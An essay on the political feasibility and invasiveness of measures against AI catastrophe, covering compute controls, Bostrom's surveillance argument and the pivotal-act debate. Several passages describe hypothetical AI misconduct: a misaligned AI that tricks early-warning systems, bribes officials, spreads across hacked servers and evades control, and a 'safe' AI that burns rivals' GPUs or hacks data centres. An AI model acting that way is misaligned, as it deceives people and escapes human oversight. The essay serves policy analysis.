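# Would the measures needed to prevent an AI catastrophe be politically possible, or too invasive?

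## What does securing the world against advanced AI mean?

Advanced AI means AI systems much more capable than those in use today. Many researchers think such systems could cause a civilization-wide catastrophe, including human extinction. Their proposals for preventing this range from having AI companies publish reports to halting development worldwide and, at the extreme, closely surveilling entire populations. The debate is partly technical, about which measures would work, and partly political, about which ones governments and the public would tolerate.

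Both sides start from the problem that one company's safe system does not protect people from another company's dangerous one, unless the safe system itself somehow protects everybody. Stopping development has the same limitation, because others can continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think a pact between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years. Those figures are guesses, but even tripled they are much shorter than the decades they think a halt might have to last. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), makes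 the same point about dangerous technologies in general, arguing that caution by the first to develop one helps only if less careful actors do not soon follow. Securing the world therefore means constraining every developer who could build a dangerous system, including those who do not believe the danger is real.

### The systems and the dangers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems on the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people. Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Scher and colleagues expect that if AGI can automate AI research, substantially superhuman systems could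 follow within months or a few years, so their draft would halt progress before such AGI exists.

A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This is a worry because developers make these systems through an automated process called training, rather than by writing the behaviour line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more (the model's weights) until the system performs well, and nobody can read off from those numbers what it will do in a situation unlike its training. Misuse is a different danger, in which the system does what its user wants, such as helping to make a new biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, classifies these attacks as malicious use and the loss of human control as a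 malfunction.

Misuse and misaligned superintelligence call for different controls. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can try to prevent misuse by screening customers and refusing requests. Screening customers doesn't protect against a misaligned superintelligence, because the danger comes from the system itself, so someone has to control its development.

Controlling who can build advanced AI mostly means controlling compute, the processing power used to train or run an AI system. Specialists measure training compute in total arithmetic operations (FLOP); the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ of them, or four million billion billion. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI runs, while running the finished model takes only a few. Training is therefore an industrial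 operation that inspectors can find. The finished model is much easier to hide, because it is stored as a file of weights. For the top open models, which anyone can download, the weights take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and it may be impossible to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. This is why most plans for a halt favour acting before training rather than after it. Barnett concedes that the hardware gap between training and running could shrink, because developers also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each task.

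### Strong enough, and possible to adopt

A measure is technically sufficient if carrying it out in full would prevent the catastrophe, whether or not anyone would carry it out. Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be "technically sufficient" if governments implemented it today, but they concede that the political will does not exist. They add that advances in AI could weaken the agreement, so it may not remain sufficient.

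Political feasibility is how likely governments are to adopt a measure and keep it in place if the relevant actors try to bring that about. The standard starting point for explaining what this likelihood depends on is the philosophical account in *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012), which *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) restates and defends. Hard constraints, such as contradictions and laws of nature, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motives, make it less likely but still possible. Hard constraints therefore determine whether an outcome is feasible at all, and soft constraints determine how feasible it is. One outcome is more feasible than another if, given the soft constraints, an agent's action is more likely to produce it. Both whether an outcome is feasible and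 how feasible it is can change over time. Someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it fluently today, whatever she tries, but may be able to in three years if she starts studying.

Most claims that a worldwide halt is "impossible" concern soft constraints, such as reluctance in Washington or Beijing. Silva's example of a soft constraint is American health care, where other countries' systems show that better arrangements exist. Political culture and vested interests block reform, but persuasion and bargaining can in principle get around them.

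David Wiens, another philosopher of feasibility, objects that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is false, because money, motivation and institutional capacity are finite too, and effort that goes into one reform is not available for another. Silva answers that any fixed limit of this kind counts as a hard constraint, and that resources differ between agents, so a senator need only vote for a bill that campaigners might spend years promoting. This answer seems right, but a version of Wiens's objection still applies to AI, because a soft constraint that takes twenty years to give way is no better than a hard one if the danger arrives in five.

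The words "if the relevant actors try" are also disputed. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, reviews the dispute through an example from the philosopher David Estlund. Dancing like a chicken in front of your boss is easy, but you will almost certainly never do it. Estlund considers the dance feasible because you would succeed if you tried. Likewise, a government that is merely unwilling to do its duty cannot claim that the duty was infeasible. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that such definitions miss the obstacles that keep people from trying at all, which may well be the main obstacles to an AI agreement. Carey accepts that feasibility claims serve several purposes, including predicting, comparing options and assigning blame. When a minister calls a treaty infeasible, one therefore has to ask whether the claim is a forecast or an excuse.

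Gilabert and Lawford-Smith treat other people's motives as soft constraints on an agent, but not the agent's own motives. Under this rule, Chinese reluctance makes a halt less feasible for an American president, but his own reluctance does not. The same rule applies in reverse to the Chinese leadership. Each side can then truthfully say that the other makes a halt unlikely, even if both would sign once they believed the other would.

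Measures to secure the world against advanced AI must be maintained as well as adopted. A government might pass strict controls in the weeks after an accident, but its successors would have to maintain them through elections, recessions and years in which nothing bad happened. If an agreement has a 95 per cent chance of surviving any given year, and the years are independent of one another, it has about a 21 per cent chance of lasting thirty years. With a 99 per cent chance each year, that rises to about 74 per cent. Real agreements are less regular, and some grow sturdier with age, but a measure that must last for decades needs a very low annual rate of failure. New pressures also arise over time. Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI among the developments that could take away governments' option of restraint, and rates it as difficult to reverse.

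### The Overton window

Political commentators usually discuss adoption in terms of the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politicians can support at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. The Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025) traces the idea to Joseph Overton, an executive at the Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. To explain to potential donors in the mid-1990s why they should fund an organisation that cannot pass laws, he lined up the policies on an issue from least to most government interference. Politicians can safely support only part of that line, but research and persuasion can shift which part.

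The Mackinac Center gives drunk driving as an example of a slow shift in the Overton window. American society took a lenient view of it in 1980, when Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving after her daughter's death. The campaign took decades, and all 50 states now have tough penalties. The window can also move away from a policy. Federal law once banned the sale of alcohol, but the ban did not last, and the Center notes that virtually no politician would bring it back today.

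The Overton window has limits as a tool for judging AI measures, and its promoters admit some of them. It describes what politicians dare to endorse, which may differ from what would work or what is true. The Mackinac Center says that the false belief about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction contributed to support for the Iraq war. Politicians are also bound by what is popular "or at least their sense of it", as the Center puts it, so a policy can look unsafe to them even when voters would accept it. The model also describes a single electorate, whereas a worldwide halt needs the consent of several governments, one of which does not face competitive elections. Finally, nobody can see the edge of the window until somebody tests it, so most confident statements about where it lies describe the recent past.

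*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that concern about catastrophic AI went from the fringe to the political mainstream in under three years, and cites the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries acknowledged catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems. This is good evidence of which dangers officials will now name in public, but weaker evidence of what they will forbid, since a government gives up very little by signing a declaration.

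### From company reports to surveillance of everyone

Invasiveness is how far a measure intrudes on people, firms or states. It can be estimated by asking whom the authorities would watch, what they would see, what they would forbid, and how hard the measure would be to undo. By these criteria, the main proposals rank roughly as follows, from least to most intrusive.

1. Company reporting: developers publish or file accounts of how they manage the risks of their models, as twelve companies did in 2025, mostly by choice, according to Bengio and colleagues.
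2. Outside audits: independent examiners get access to models and internal records, and check what the company claims.
3. Chip tracking: authorities record who makes, sells and holds AI chips, and where the chips are.
4. Data-centre inspection: inspectors or tamper-resistant devices check what large clusters of chips are doing, above all whether they are training a new model or running an old one.
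5. An enforced pause: governments forbid training above a set amount of compute and put pressure on states that refuse to join.
6. Bans on research: the law forbids work that would make dangerous AI cheaper to build or the other controls easier to evade.
7. Control of personal devices: governments restrict or monitor what people can run on their own computers.
8. Surveillance of everyone: the state watches the whole population closely enough to stop a forbidden act before anyone completes it, a capacity that Bostrom thinks some future technology might make necessary.

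People in other positions would order the measures differently. A research ban affects few people, since only a small number of researchers can advance the most capable systems, but it restricts what they may study and publish. A defence ministry with AI chips in a secret facility might find foreign inspectors harder to accept than a ban on certain academic papers. The measures can also be combined, as in MIRI's draft, which contains chip tracking, inspection, a pause on large training runs and research bans.

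People call both chip tracking and device control "surveillance", but the two have little in common when judged by the four tests. Under chip tracking, the authorities watch an industry. A handful of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Scher and colleagues' draft would require chips to move to a monitored site above a limit equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would come near the limit. The authorities see how many chips there are, who owns them and where they are, but not what anybody types into a chatbot. Tracking by itself forbids little apart from concealment. A later government could end it by closing the register, but might not be able to restart it, since a wide spread of untracked hardware might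 be effectively irreversible, Barnett thinks. Finding the chips that companies have already sold would be more intrusive, and for this the MIRI draft would use intelligence agencies, the monitoring of power consumption, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers.

Device control would become relevant only if algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that lowers the compute required for a given level of capability, went very far. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. He thinks that governance through compute would likely become infeasible if a single consumer GPU, the graphics card in a gaming computer, were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A government determined to prevent such training anyway would have to control the cards themselves. It would have to monitor which programs every owner of a capable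 computer runs, including private work, because training a model looks much like rendering a film from the outside. It would also be forbidding the free use of an ordinary household object. The system would be hard to undo, since the controls would be built into every machine on sale, and later governments would have a motive to keep a mechanism that can also block other kinds of program. Supporting a register of data-centre chips does not commit anyone to device control. Critics who fear that the register would lead to control of laptops have to explain how that would happen, and they can point to falling compute requirements.

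## When would preventing catastrophe require watching everyone?

The best-known argument for surveilling a whole population to save it comes from a 2019 article by Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. AI is only one of the article's examples.

He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided the black ones through luck rather than careful policy.

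His main illustration is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the alternative history, a battery, some glass and a piece of metal are enough. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. A ban on nuclear physics would have led physicists to guess the reason for it. If the state confiscated glass and batteries, people would hide some. A few people would use the bomb out of hatred, for ransom, because of a delusion or out of curiosity. In the optimistic version, governments keep control through informers, house raids, constant monitoring and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, society breaks down until nobody can assemble a bomb any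 more.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. It states that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible to do things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
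2. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue their own interests, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that world GDP falls by more than half and stays that low for over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. The threshold is lower than extinction because the hypothesis is meant for weighing drastic remedies, and even people who distrust state surveillance might accept much more of it to prevent losses on that scale.

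Bostrom then reaches surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Ending all invention is unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy only delays rediscovery. Restricting materials works for uranium but not for something as common as glass, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Two general remedies remain. One is preventive policing, with surveillance and interception good enough to stop almost anyone from completing a forbidden act. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate against their immediate interests.

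### Which dangers call for policing and which for treaties

The two remedies suit different dangers, which the article sorts by who does the damage and why.

| Vulnerability | Example | Who does the damage | What would stabilise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups with very unusual motives | Preventive policing, and global governance if any state refuses to police |
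| Type-2a | "Safe first strike": nuclear powers that gain by attacking first | A few powerful actors with ordinary motives | Global governance |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming": the same emissions, several times the heating | A great many people, each doing slight harm for private gain | Usually ordinary law enforcement, with global governance to make every state enforce |
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk | More caution and study, if nobody less careful follows |

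Preventive policing does little to prevent a safe first strike, because a government with perfect control of its own citizens still has the same reasons to attack. It may even increase the danger, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. Preventive policing is also rarely needed to deal with worse global warming. Emissions build up slowly, so the state can fine polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few escape.

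Some dangers need both remedies. If one person could release a pathogen that killed billions, a single country without effective controls would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the country refused the controls because its constitution protects privacy.

### Where advanced AI fits

Which of these dangers advanced AI resembles depends mainly on who can build it. As long as training a leading model takes industrial-scale resources, only rich companies and states can do it, and the closest match is the safe first strike. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in this class because a leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a more reckless rival.

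He illustrates the same pressure with a variation on the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. In the variation, the calculations give a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and settling the matter would take another ten years. The project's leaders would want to wait, but they might go ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Watching private citizens would do nothing about an AI race of this kind, since none of them owns a large data centre. The few developers who do would need an agreement that binds them all and a way to check that everyone complies.

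The danger is different if developers would continue even without rivals because they believed their system was safe. In 1954 American scientists calculated that their Castle Bravo bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. A similar mistake about superintelligence would be a Type-0 disaster. Police and treaty inspectors would not prevent it if they also thought the system was safe.

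The comparison with easy nukes would be apt if ordinary people could build or run the dangerous system at home. It fits misuse closely, for example if anyone could download a model able to guide a novice through making a pandemic weapon. It fits misaligned superintelligence less well, because people could cause the catastrophe without wanting destruction. Somebody who trains a misaligned AI may only want money, or to see whether it can be done. The police would then have to stop far more people than the apocalyptic residual, the few who want mass destruction. But people with these ordinary motives fear prison, so ordinary deterrence would stop some of them.

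The argument for preventive policing is also limited to acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as releasing a plague. Training a powerful AI is a legal business, and a government would have to change that before it could police the training on these grounds.

### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive preventive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other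 sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of the other ways such a system could be used.

Bostrom says how well this would work depends on how long the forbidden act takes, how visible it is and whether an observer can tell it apart from innocent behaviour. Writing dangerous AI software is hard to tell apart from harmless programming. In an online discussion of the article, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, one reader imagined a monitoring officer who receives code from a programmer in a basement and cannot understand it. Most programmers could not judge the code's safety at a glance, and the reader argued that software able to judge any program's safety would already be close to the dangerous kind. Another participant suggested judging the programmer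 instead, by whether he is an expert in machine learning, has read about superintelligence and has shut himself away. That description would fit many harmless researchers, and using it would make reading a reason for suspicion.

Bostrom writes that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is a condition in his argument, not an estimate of what the equipment costs. When he made the claim in 2019, there were about 7.7 billion people and world GDP was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, so the system would have taken about 1.2 per cent of GDP, slightly more than he claimed. Adjusted for purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion and the share about 0.8 per cent, which fits his claim. Growth and inflation have since brought the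 share at market exchange rates down to around 1 per cent, or $1.12 trillion a year for 8 billion people.

The tags would also take a larger share of income in poor countries than the world average. Where income is $1,000 per head, $140 is 14 per cent of it, so richer countries would have to subsidise the tags or accept gaps in coverage. Still, money is probably not the main obstacle. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI assists authoritarian rule, says large-scale surveillance has become dramatically cheaper and less labour-intensive, and Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

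### False alarms

Accuracy is a harder problem than cost. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from attempting mass destruction. Suppose one in a million is plotting it, which makes 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people. A detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would still flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for each plotter.

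Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. In this example, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. The detector would flag ten times as many innocent people, so it would have to cut its false alarms to one person in 10,000 to meet even that standard. Each prisoner would then have about a 1 per cent chance of being guilty. That is close to the threshold in another extreme measure he mentions, locking up anyone whom some set of unreliable indicators makes more than 1 per cent likely to attack a city.

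The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Panopticon, where officers would check each alarm before anyone was jailed. If they cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged and never cleared a plotter, about 80,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion, ten for each plotter.

But the tags would check people continuously. If 0.1 per cent of people set off a false alarm each day, the officers would face 8 million false alarms daily, and about 31 per cent of the population would set off at least one within a year, assuming alarms fell at random. As a safeguard against abuse, Bostrom suggests showing each anonymised feed to 100 random citizens and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten vote to do so. For 8 million alarms, that would take 800 million viewings a day, one for every ten people on Earth.

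A detector that caught 99 per cent of the 8,000 plotters would still miss 80. With easy nukes, that might mean 80 ruined cities, and with a weapon that lets one person kill billions, it would mean failure. A more sensitive detector would catch more plotters but raise more false alarms. A cheaper version would tag only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". Tagging the 8 million at $140 each would cost about $1.1 billion a year, but it would miss any plotter who wasn't on the list.

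### What the argument claims

Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He acknowledges the danger of tyranny and sketches some safeguards against it, but does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He counts it as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, weighted roughly by how likely it is to be true. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as requiring background checks in some biological laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

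He doubts that the world can wait until a black ball comes into view before building a surveillance system. A reliable one would take many years to build, and the warning might come only hours or days ahead, for instance if a blogger explained how anybody could turn a newly published result into a weapon. States might therefore have to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. This reasoning is strong for a biological recipe that spreads overnight, but weaker for AI that takes a large data centre and months of training, because inspectors would have more time to act.

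The probability of the hypothesis is a matter of judgement. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that it is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies and because even an invention that wiped everyone out would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that catastrophic technologies are extremely unlikely to appear even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now, and he sees a range of positions in between.

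He nonetheless takes the danger seriously, because people can live for a long time beside a hazard that only better science reveals. He illustrates this with an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, they might be able to burn everything with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but his point doesn't depend on the details being right.

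### How many people want mass destruction?

The figure of one in a million is a guess supported by a few cases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and, in Bostrom's view, would probably have used them. A sceptic can answer that many violent groups want concessions and so may be open to bargaining, and that people who want destruction for its own sake are rare and seldom competent. Attacks that kill vast numbers of people have also stayed rare, although some are already possible. This is good evidence about today's technology, but the hypothesis concerns technology so easy to use that an attacker's incompetence would no longer prevent mass killing.

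The guess about the number of plotters matters more for some weapons than for others. The threshold of 15 per cent of 8 billion people is 1.2 billion deaths. With 8,000 plotters, each would have to kill 150,000 people to reach it, which one bomb in a city might do. If only one person in a hundred million were a plotter, there would be 80 of them, and each would have to kill 15 million. Easy nukes might then not devastate civilization, but a pathogen that let one person kill billions still would. Mass surveillance also becomes more wasteful when plotters are rarer. With 80 of them, the detector with a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate would flag 100,000 innocent people for each plotter.

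The controls may also affect the number of plotters. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of such plotters. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He argues that surveillance that slid towards tyranny could produce more of the people it was meant to stop, so he recommends work on deradicalisation instead. He supports this with the novel and general scholarship on totalitarianism, not a count of actual terrorists, so the size of the effect is unknown.

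Bostrom had already argued that shrinking the residual would help only a little. He estimates that halving it might reduce the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction by 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many destroyers a future technology would require. It might be one or thousands, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual moves it by 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty covers three to six powers of ten, the chance of devastation falls by 0.3 divided by three to six, or 5 to 10 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, surveillance that doubled the residual would add only about as much risk as halving it removes, which limits Ćirković's objection.

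### Would narrower controls do?

Real nuclear weapons show that a well-placed control can make universal surveillance unnecessary. Bombs are scarce because weapons-grade material is hard to get, and governments can guard that material without watching everybody. Energy is not the obstacle, since Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. One participant in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* also doubts that the world needs a global Orwellian state, but suggests something almost as sweeping. The participant argues that the US government could secretly monitor all research that involves computers, using machine learning instead of a huge staff, because the manufacture of computers and phones passes through narrow bottlenecks. Governments could also use those bottlenecks for a much narrower control, such as tracking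 AI chips. Bostrom does not deny that targeted controls can work, but he answers that they cover only some dangers and may stop working, as they would if the necessary ingredients were already everywhere. The case for narrow controls on AI is therefore good only as long as dangerous systems need scarce hardware.

Ćirković proposes acting earlier, by mapping possible technologies so that researchers can identify the catastrophic ones, which Bostrom calls black balls, and avoid developing them. He compares the task to car repair, which looks hopeless to an owner facing thousands of parts but is routine for a mechanic who knows how groups of parts fit together. He presents the mapping as an addition to Bostrom's framework and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon might still be necessary.

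Mapping dangers could also lead people to them. Nielsen thinks early warnings about AI inspired several power-seeking people to found what became the leading AI companies. Mapping would also do little to help control superintelligence, since its possible dangers are already widely known and companies are pursuing it anyway.

Nielsen suspects that catastrophe can be avoided without a Panopticon, though he doesn't say how. He also asks whether engineers and lawyers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave ordinary liberties intact. He prefers this goal to provably safe AI, because bad actors could still build AI that isn't safe. He notes that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, so designers have hardly begun to try to provide such guarantees. That is a reason to do the research,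 but no such guarantee exists yet, and any guarantee would have to survive changes of government.

The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends the opposite course, faster and broader progress. Its central claim is that dangerous inventions have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could stop bioterrorism as surely as surveillance of every laboratory. If every dangerous invention has an antidote that can be discovered, making several discoveries at once makes it more likely that the antidote arrives before the danger or together with it. Faster discovery also shortens the wait for an antidote that arrives after the danger.

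This is a sound objection to any claim that surveillance is the only remedy, but it does not refute the hypothesis. A technology with a timely antidote would not devastate civilization by default, so it would not be a black ball. The essay's argument also depends on antidotes existing and on people surviving until they arrive. Halving a ten-year wait for a vaccine does not help if the pathogen kills within weeks. The order of events matters even more with superintelligence, because a misaligned system far more capable than humans might prevent anyone from developing an antidote afterwards. The defence would have to be ready first, and might itself have to be an advanced AI.

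## Could one safe advanced AI protect everyone by acceptable means?

If the defence against a misaligned superintelligence has to be another advanced AI, a careful company could try to build a safe one first and use it to protect everyone. This would not require governments to agree on a worldwide halt to AI development, or people to wear surveillance devices ("freedom tags"). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2022 that this plan fails if the company keeps to acceptable means, because a safe system that does useful work and harms nobody leaves competitors free to build an unsafe one a few months later. He concluded that the company would have to carry out a pivotal act, a decisive action that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI.

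Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's GPUs with tiny self-replicating machines designed by the AI. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it to show roughly how much power an adequate act would take. He says that every adequate act he knows of is also outside the Overton window. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that no weak act would be enough. If some harmless step could stop every other developer, people could take it today without an AI. Since they can't, the act requires an AI that can do things people couldn't work out for themselves, and such an AI is dangerous if its builders have made a mistake.

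The problem is therefore technical as well as political. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of a 2021 online chat, Yudkowsky put the technical problem first. He expected the second developer to be three months to two years behind the first, and thought that making a powerful enough AI safe would take longer than that. Critch reminded him that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't attempt it. Even if the builders make their AI safe, the political argument still stands.

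### Why a safe AI might not be enough

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, identified the political premise of Yudkowsky's argument in an online comment and called it Claim A. According to this claim, the only defence against an out-of-control AGI that wants to kill everyone is aggressive action outside the Overton window, such as preventing anyone from creating that AGI, even with help from a safe AGI that is at least as capable.

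Byrnes thinks defenders would have to succeed everywhere, because an attacker needs only one opening. Preventing an engineered virus would require every capable laboratory to comply. Giving away a safe AI design would help only if every other developer used it, and he expects that eventually one won't. If twelve developers each independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting the design, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 28 per cent.

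A defensive AI would also need permission to access the systems it protects. To defend a power grid or an army's drones, it would have to repair their software and watch for attempts to deceive the people who run them. Byrnes expects long delays before any military trusts a new AI with that much control, especially over nuclear weapons. The hostile AI could act without permission. It might start a nuclear war by tricking an early-warning system or bribing someone at a Siberian radar station, while running in a New Zealand data centre that the war would leave undamaged.

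Byrnes also doubts that the company would give the necessary orders, because a company careful enough to build a safe AGI would probably be careful about what it let the system do. He imagines the AI telling managers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that it should improve itself drastically and then study every way to destroy the world so that it can defend against them. The managers refuse and go back to publishing papers on cancer, and eventually a less careful company's AI kills everyone. He also finds it hard to imagine the managers approving a search for dangerous projects if it meant hacking every data centre in the world, including secret military ones.

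Even willing managers would have to obey the law. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that an AI that follows its owners' intentions inherits their legal limits. An AI working for a private security firm could protect its clients' servers but do little outside them. A police AI would have to wait for a crime and could not act abroad, while an army's AI could act abroad only at the risk of war. A hostile AI, meanwhile, could spread across hacked servers and hire people with stolen money. The defending AI would have some advantages, including lawful funds, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Legislators could also give it wider powers, though Barten and Martin warn that those powers might themselves be a threat.

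### What a head start could buy

Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied to Byrnes that a long enough lead could make it unnecessary to attack competitors. A safe AGI that improved itself quickly could develop far better technology than anyone else, build self-replicating factories in space and acquire enough military hardware to neutralise later attacks, all without entering any state's territory. People already take commercial asteroid mining seriously, although it is unclear whether the Outer Space Treaty allows anyone to take resources from space.

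If this worked, Claim A would be false. But it would leave one company with more industrial and military power than any government, and governments would probably not treat that as ordinary business, even if each step were legal. It would also require the company to let its AI improve itself rapidly, which Byrnes's cautious managers refuse to allow.

Others in the discussion argued more modestly that most developers do not want an AI that kills them, so many would copy a safe design, if only to save work. They added that AI systems could watch for pathogens and suspicious purchases locally and legally, and that one country might be able to protect itself without every other country's cooperation. Byrnes objected that a hostile AI could combine a pandemic with blackouts and captured drones. One reply was that killing everyone would still be hard, because people can isolate themselves and armies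 can guard food and water.

One participant also suggested that the Overton window could shift dramatically if someone detected a weapon able to kill everyone. That seems plausible, but it would help only if the weapon were detected early enough for new powers to matter. Byrnes said he felt much more strongly that people needed to find out whether a pivotal act was necessary than that one was necessary.

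### Critch's case against planning to act alone

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that if other projects continue after the first safe AGI is built, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes human extinction. But he rejects the conclusion that the first company should use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

His main objection is that the plan does damage before anyone carries it out. The company would have to hire people willing to attack the rest of the world, and other organisations would not want to work with it. As it grew, its staff would suspect one another of disloyalty. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Rivals would hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their property and safety, and take more risks to build a powerful AI first.

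Critch wants humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices whose electromagnetic pulses disable electronics, but he objects to AI companies planning to build them. He argues that before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts have considered this option but doubt that evidence would persuade the United Nations or anyone else with enough power, in which case "humanity should do it" is not a plan.

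In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes a change that many institutions would make together. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that shut down equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Different companies and states would design the emitters and install them in different countries. This could happen step by step, and no laboratory would frighten the others by planning to change the whole world alone.

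Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence the organisers would use against countries that refused. He said he talks about burning GPUs so that nobody can overlook how frightening an adequate plan is. Other commenters noted that software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for the AI to hack, and that a false alarm could set off a weapon in another country.

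Critch's proposal is a good answer to the problem of racing, since rivals have less reason to fear a measure that many states have agreed to. But it doesn't answer Claim A well, because a network that inspects the world's computers and disables suspicious ones would be among the most invasive measures anyone has proposed, whoever ran it. Critch claims only that a shared process is safer and more practical than one company acting alone, not that his example would be sufficient or that humanity will manage to coordinate.

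### Making the world harder to attack

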